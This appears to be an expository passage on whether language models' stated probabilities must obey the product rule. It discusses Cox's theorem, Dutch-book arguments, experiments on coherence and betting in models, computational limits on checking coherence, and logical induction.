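Most of the tests also use small sets of events, usually two to fourteen questions, so a model that passes could still fail on a larger set. The number of failures depends heavily on how large a gap the researcher tolerates. None of these experiments checked whether a single rescaling would make all of a model's answers coherent, so they do not show how many of the violations would still count under the more lenient standard of Cox's theorem.

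### Consistent answers can still be wrong

In Potash's experiment, inconsistency was a useful sign of error. For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5 log-odds, the average error was two to five times as large as when it was below 0.1. Some of this relationship is unavoidable, because two estimates of the same probability that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

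A small gap is much weaker evidence, since both estimates can share the same error. Even where the gap was below 0.1, the average error was between 0.21 and 0.41 log-odds, depending on the model. Replacing the direct answer with the weighted average is not a reliable fix, because the weighted average was closer to the truth in fewer than half the cases for every model.

A model can also do well on calibration, a common test of accuracy, and still be incoherent. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the events given a probability of 0.7 happen. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that models whose confidence appeared well calibrated gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31 percent of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these violations unchanged.

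Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to correct both problems in a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with a news search. For each of 1,587 questions, another model wrote related ones: the opposite event, a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series in which each event implies the next. The original forecasts were far from coherent. Credences in an event and its opposite had an average squared error of 0.047, or a typical miss of about 0.22. None of the related questions was conditional, so the researchers did not test the product rule.

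The simplest repair moves the forecasts to a nearby consistent set. This removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that the total score across all the related questions improves, but not the score on the one question a user cares about. An untrained language model asked to reconcile the forecasts also made them consistent, but worsened the Brier score by 4 percent. Averaging ten forecasts of each event improved the Brier score by 6.6 percent but removed less than half of the violations of the sum rule.

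Yuan and colleagues got the best accuracy by training a second, smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. The Brier score improved by 9.3 percent, and the violations fell by 82 to 90 percent. When they withheld the reasoning from the second model, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 percent. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the evidence behind the forecasts rather than from making the numbers agree.

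## Whether the premises of either argument are true of a trained model

Breaking the product rule counts against a model only if the model was supposed to follow it. The claim that a language model "must" obey the rule can mean four things. As a theorem, it means that no system of this kind could break the rule. As a norm of rational belief, it means that a model can break the rule but shouldn't. As a prediction, it means that training will lead capable models to follow the rule. As a design requirement, it means that people want to use the model's probabilities in ways that depend on the rule. The table lists what each argument would need in order to support each claim.

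| Meaning of "must" | Cox's theorem needs | The Dutch-book argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Numbers that meet all of Cox's requirements (and the rule then holds only after a rescaling) | Nothing would be enough, since the argument allows violations and describes their cost |
| Norm | A model with credences, and a reason why they should meet the requirements | A model with credences that justify buying and selling at matching prices |
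| Prediction | Training that favours numbers meeting the requirements | Training or competition that punishes sure losses |
| Design requirement | Users who need one consistent scale of credibility | Users who multiply the numbers by money or other costs |

The conclusion of Cox's theorem holds for the token probabilities of a left-to-right model, but the chain rule guarantees this without either argument. The conclusion does not hold for the credences that models state, because models have stated sets of three credences that violate the chain rule.

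A prediction that trained models will have coherent credences needs to identify what would make them coherent. Nobody bets against a model during ordinary training, and no step of that training checks whether the model meets Cox's requirements. The evidence that more capable models are more coherent is mixed. Imran and colleagues found a link between ability and Bayesian updating in models that had only been through pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text. Matta and colleagues compared nine models and found no clear relation between size and most of their measures of coherence.

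Ku and colleagues recommend using a model's training objective to predict its behaviour, including its errors. GPT-4, an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A similar pull towards common numbers would make credences incoherent. For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.7 to snow and 0.6 to a late train given snow should give 0.42 to both happening, but it might give 0.4 instead because that number is much more common.

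Developers can justify coherence as a design requirement by the purpose it serves, without a proof. Potash argues that developers who want to build safe systems out of probability judgments, as in the Scientist AI proposal, need to measure directly whether those judgments are coherent. But some designers might want incoherence. Goldstein suggests in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that it could be a safety feature, because people could take resources from a dangerous AI by offering it a series of trades that it would accept and always lose on overall.

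### Cox's requirements and the wording of a question

Cox's theorem assumes that a proposition has one plausibility in each state of information, and that equivalent propositions have equal plausibility. Trained models' answers change with the wording of a question, so the models meet neither condition exactly.

Counting the whole prompt as part of the state of information would satisfy the first condition, but Cox's theorem would then not constrain how answers to different prompts relate. A casual question and a formal one would put the model in different states, so it could answer them differently without violating the condition. But the product rule relates plausibilities that share the same background information X. The questions about snow, about a late train if it snows, and about both are three different prompts, so each would have its own X. Asking them in one chat doesn't help, because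 each later prompt also contains the earlier answers.

The alternative is to treat each answer as an imperfect reading of a credence that doesn't depend on wording. Matta and colleagues take this approach and cite Cox and Ramsey to explain why the underlying credences should obey the product rule. They recognise that a violation could occur because the credences are incoherent or because the method of measuring them is unreliable. One of their methods asks the same question sixteen times and uses the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. Rewording the question changed this confidence by 0.16 on average, so at least part of the problem lies in the measurement.

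Their test of the product rule has another weakness. It uses two-step questions, such as "In which country was the author of this novel born?" It compares the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in the correct author multiplied by its confidence about the birthplace once told who the author is. The average difference was 0.257 for Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model.

But suppose the model assigns 0.9 to Smith being the author and 1 to Smith having been born in Canada. The real author is Jones, to whom it assigns 0.1, and its most probable birthplace for Jones is France, at 0.4. It should then answer "Canada" with a confidence of about 0.9, but the test requires 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. One probability distribution can produce all of these credences, so the model is wrong about the author but not incoherent. The same problem affects the finding that models were often less confident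 about logically easier questions. Here the "easier" question, where Jones was born, gets 0.4, and the harder one, where the author was born, gets 0.9.

### A test for F

Cox also assumes that the plausibility of "A and B" is a function F of two numbers, the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. A researcher can test this without knowing F. If a model gives the same two numbers in two different cases but different credences for the conjunctions, no such function exists. The assumption failed in the earlier example of snow and rain, because the inputs were 0.5 and 0.6 both times but the conjunctions got 0.4 and 0.3.

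Exact matches are rare, but F must also increase with both of its inputs, so if another pair of propositions gets 0.55 and 0.65, their conjunction must get more than 0.4. An answer of 0.4 or less would also show that no suitable F exists.

The test needs to allow for rounding. A coherent system that rounds to whole percentages could state 0.50 and 0.60 and then give 0.29, 0.30 or 0.31 to the conjunction. If it rounds to one decimal place, even the credences in the running example could be coherent, because 0.549, 0.649 and 0.356 satisfy the product rule and round to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4.

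Rounding also prevents the written numbers from meeting Cox's requirements. A system that answers in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, too few for any version of the theorem that Halpern knew of. The theorem could apply at most to a finer-grained quantity underlying the answers.

If the test shows that no F exists, even after allowing for rounding, Cox's theorem does not apply to the model. A defender could reply that the model ought to have an F, but this turns a premise of the theorem into a norm. The defender would then need a separate argument for why the credence in "A and B" should depend only on F's two inputs, and Van Horn found no completely compelling reason for that choice.

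### Would a model trade at its stated numbers?

The Dutch-book argument assumes that a system will buy or sell any bet at its stated credence and accept any combination of such bets. Filbry and colleagues call the link between credences and prices the fair-price assumption. Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade on the forecasts they collected, so the "profit" in their results measures incoherence, not financial return.

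*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models bet according to the probabilities they state. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for a probability and, in separate prompts, offered bets. The bets won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event happened and lost one point if it didn't. A model that bets according to its credence should accept the 2-point bet when the credence is above 1/3, and the 19-point bet when it is above 1/20.

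GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds are shown, came close to this pattern. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described a decision as a bet than when it described the same decision in terms of a threshold or how bad errors would be. Their choices still followed a single underlying quantity, but the scale seemed to change with the description. Cox's theorem allows any increasing scale, but it requires the same scale for every description of a choice.

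These results support only part of the betting premise. The models could accept or refuse a bet but could not take the other side, and refusing a bet is different from selling it. Someone with Walley's separate buying and selling prices would also refuse some bets. Each bet concerned a single event, so the experiment didn't test combinations of bets or called-off bets. The models also had only points to lose.

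Combining the trades is less of a problem for the Dutch-book argument when it is applied to a model than to a person, who can see all three trades and refuse the last one. A model that receives the three offers in separate sessions considers each without knowing about the other two, so it will accept all three if it accepts each one alone. The package principle then holds in practice, whether or not it is justified.

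If a company lets a model trade on its behalf, the company bears any losses. This gives the company a good reason to want the model's prices to be coherent, but it doesn't show that a model with incoherent prices has made a mistake by its own standards.

### The case that some models should be coherent

A norm of rational belief applies only to something that has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some language models have them. On their account, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it.

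By this standard, they argue, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. The picture's purpose is to predict text, and a simpler, false picture might do that better. Like a toaster, such a model is neither rational nor irrational. Further training that rewards truthful answers gives the model's internal states a new purpose. If the model now aims at truth, its credences should be as accurate as possible, and the accuracy argument gives it a reason to follow the rules of probability.

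The argument depends on what the further training rewards. Hofweber and colleagues recognise that human raters reward what they believe, which may be false. They also point out that training on contradictory text works against rewards for truthfulness. A model that answers inconsistently might therefore be modelling text well rather than failing to be rational. To derive the product rule, their argument would also need the convention of scoring a conditional credence only when its condition is true.

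### Goldstein's case against

Goldstein argues that a system can't be ideally rational if it chooses its words by their probability. Suppose a model is unsure which of three coherent forecasts is right.

| Forecast | Probability that the model follows it | Snow, late train | Snow, punctual train | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

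If the model always writes its most probable answer, it follows the first forecast in giving 0.3 to snow with a late train and 0.4 to snow with a punctual one. But it gives only 0.3 to snow overall, because the other two forecasts agree on that number and have a combined probability of 0.6. If each bet pays $100, the model would buy the bets on the two combinations for $70 in total and sell the bet on snow overall for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. Drawing answers at random is worse, because the model can then give different probabilities for the same question.

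The same forecasts also lead the model to break the product rule. They give the probability of a late train given snow as 0.43, 0.33 and 0.67, so the model writes 0.43. Multiplying this by the model's 0.3 for snow gives 0.13, but the model has given 0.3 as the probability of snow and a late train together.

A person in this position would average the forecasts and state 0.21, 0.25 and 0.46, which are coherent. Goldstein thinks the difference is fundamental, because people act by weighing how good and how likely the outcomes are, while a model picks the text most likely to come next. Hofweber and colleagues define credence using a model's probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing. Goldstein similarly objects that even if those probabilities are coherent, they don't combine with desires to produce actions, which is part of what beliefs do.

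The argument works only if the model is unsure which number to write. Goldstein expects this uncertainty to persist, because training text contains many different answers and training discourages extreme predictions. But GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave Andrews and Sarkar the same answer when they repeated a question. A model that reasons before it answers can also calculate the average of the forecasts and then be almost certain which number to write. Goldstein has therefore shown that choosing words by their probability can cause incoherence, but not that it always will.

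### Evidence since the dispute began

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street argue that scientists who describe a model as 75 percent confident usually mean it literally, and that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This shows that the network contains information about truth, but a system whose desires happened to match the truth would produce the same result.

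Keeling and Street also doubt the usual measurements of a model's credence. The share of "yes" answers over many trials depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Changing the temperature changes the measured confidence but presumably not the credence. They suggest that the temperature used in training is the least arbitrary choice, but see no established reason why even the answer frequencies at that temperature should match a credence.

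Smolin and Wilder avoid some of these doubts by asking whether credences help predict what a model does. They assigned each case a single hidden number, estimated it from some of a model's responses, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. A single stated probability did over 90 percent as well as an estimate from all the other responses. These results weaken Goldstein's earlier argument that token probabilities explain a model's behaviour better than beliefs do, though they don't settle what a belief is.

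The experiment did not test whether the model's credences follow the product rule, because each case involved only one uncertain proposition. A model could bet exactly as its stated credences suggest and still break the rule by giving 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 to the three propositions about snow and the train. A norm applies only to a believer who can break it, so the possibility of such a violation allows the product rule to be a norm for the model.

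Some philosophers treat coherence as a requirement for having beliefs. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. If coherence had to be perfect, a model that broke the product rule would have no credences, and so could not have irrational ones. Under a looser standard, such a model could still have credences, and they could be irrational. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports that credences estimated with probes were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest changes to become coherent.

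It is also hard to decide whether the credences belong to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. This suggests that credences can differ somewhat between conversations, although reasoning from one conversation still helped to predict answers in another.

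If the believer is a single conversation, three answers from three conversations belong to three believers and don't violate any norm. Goldstein also allows that the "agent of the context" might be coherent even if the underlying model isn't. This would excuse many of the violations researchers found by asking questions separately. But it doesn't help a user who needs to combine the three answers, so the design requirement remains.

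### Logical omniscience

Both arguments also require certainty about every logical truth, however complicated, which no real system can achieve. A reasoner that met this requirement would be logically omniscient, meaning that it would recognise every logical consequence of its beliefs.

Checking even a finite list of credences for coherence can be hard. Suppose a system is certain of three statements: exactly one of the morning and noon trains will be late, exactly one of the noon and evening trains will be late, and exactly one of the morning and evening trains will be late. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. A bettor who sells the system a $1 bet on each statement collects $3 and pays back at most $2, but a bettor who looks at only two of the statements can't find a guaranteed profit.

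Dragonevskiy cites the general result that checking a set of credences for full coherence is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for solving any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

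Deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is an NP-complete problem. It is in NP because any n coherent credences can be produced by a probability distribution over at most n + 1 possible outcomes, and anyone can check that distribution quickly. It is as hard as any problem in NP because it includes satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. If every condition in a list of logical conditions is given a credence of 1, the credences are coherent exactly when all the conditions can be true together. No polynomial-time method can therefore check every set of credences unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

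Checking the product rule for three stated numbers takes one multiplication, so this result doesn't excuse the system in the running example. The difficulty comes from long chains of connected propositions. Dragonevskiy therefore defines degrees of coherence by limiting the bettor to groups of at most k related propositions. For any fixed k, a computer can check all the groups in polynomial time.

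Dragonevskiy predicted that training against bettors at one level would improve coherence on new examples at that level but not on more complex patterns. But in the first training experiment, the improvement carried over to a more complex pattern in every run. Half of those runs had collapsed into uninformative answers, so this result may be weak evidence of what the models had learned.

### Logical induction

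*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) relaxes full coherence in a different way. It describes a market that sets a price each day for every sentence in a mathematical language, while a separate program slowly proves theorems. The traders are programs that must calculate their trades in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

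The logical induction standard allows mistakes, except those that a fast program can profit from forever. Suppose the market's prices for a sentence and its denial add up to 90 cents every day. A trader can buy both each day and be certain of getting a dollar back. Its gains have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually close the gap. If the gap appears on only one day, the trader gains ten cents and the market still meets the standard, although that one day would be a fault under the Dutch-book argument.

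The standard also permits uncertainty about logical truths. Full coherence requires a credence of 0 or 1 in the claim that a particular digit of pi, far beyond those calculated so far, is a 7, because mathematics already determines the answer. A logical inductor can assign such claims a credence near 0.1 until it has time to work out the digits, provided that no fast trading strategy can exploit a pattern in them.

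Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders with limited budgets and looks for prices at which their combined trades can't make money. Over time, the prices converge to a single probability distribution. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also doesn't provide a new argument for the product rule, because Garrabrant and colleagues define a conditional price as a ratio of two ordinary prices, capped at 1.

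Unlike this market, a language model with fixed weights doesn't adjust its answers when traders profit from them. No finite set of answers can show whether a system meets the standard, since a logical inductor may be badly incoherent for a long time before it improves. The theory does show that a reasoner with limited computing power can have a demanding standard for its credences without being logically omniscient. A system that kept giving 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 to new cases like the snow and the train would fail that standard if it traded at those numbers, because a very simple program could take ten cents from it each time.
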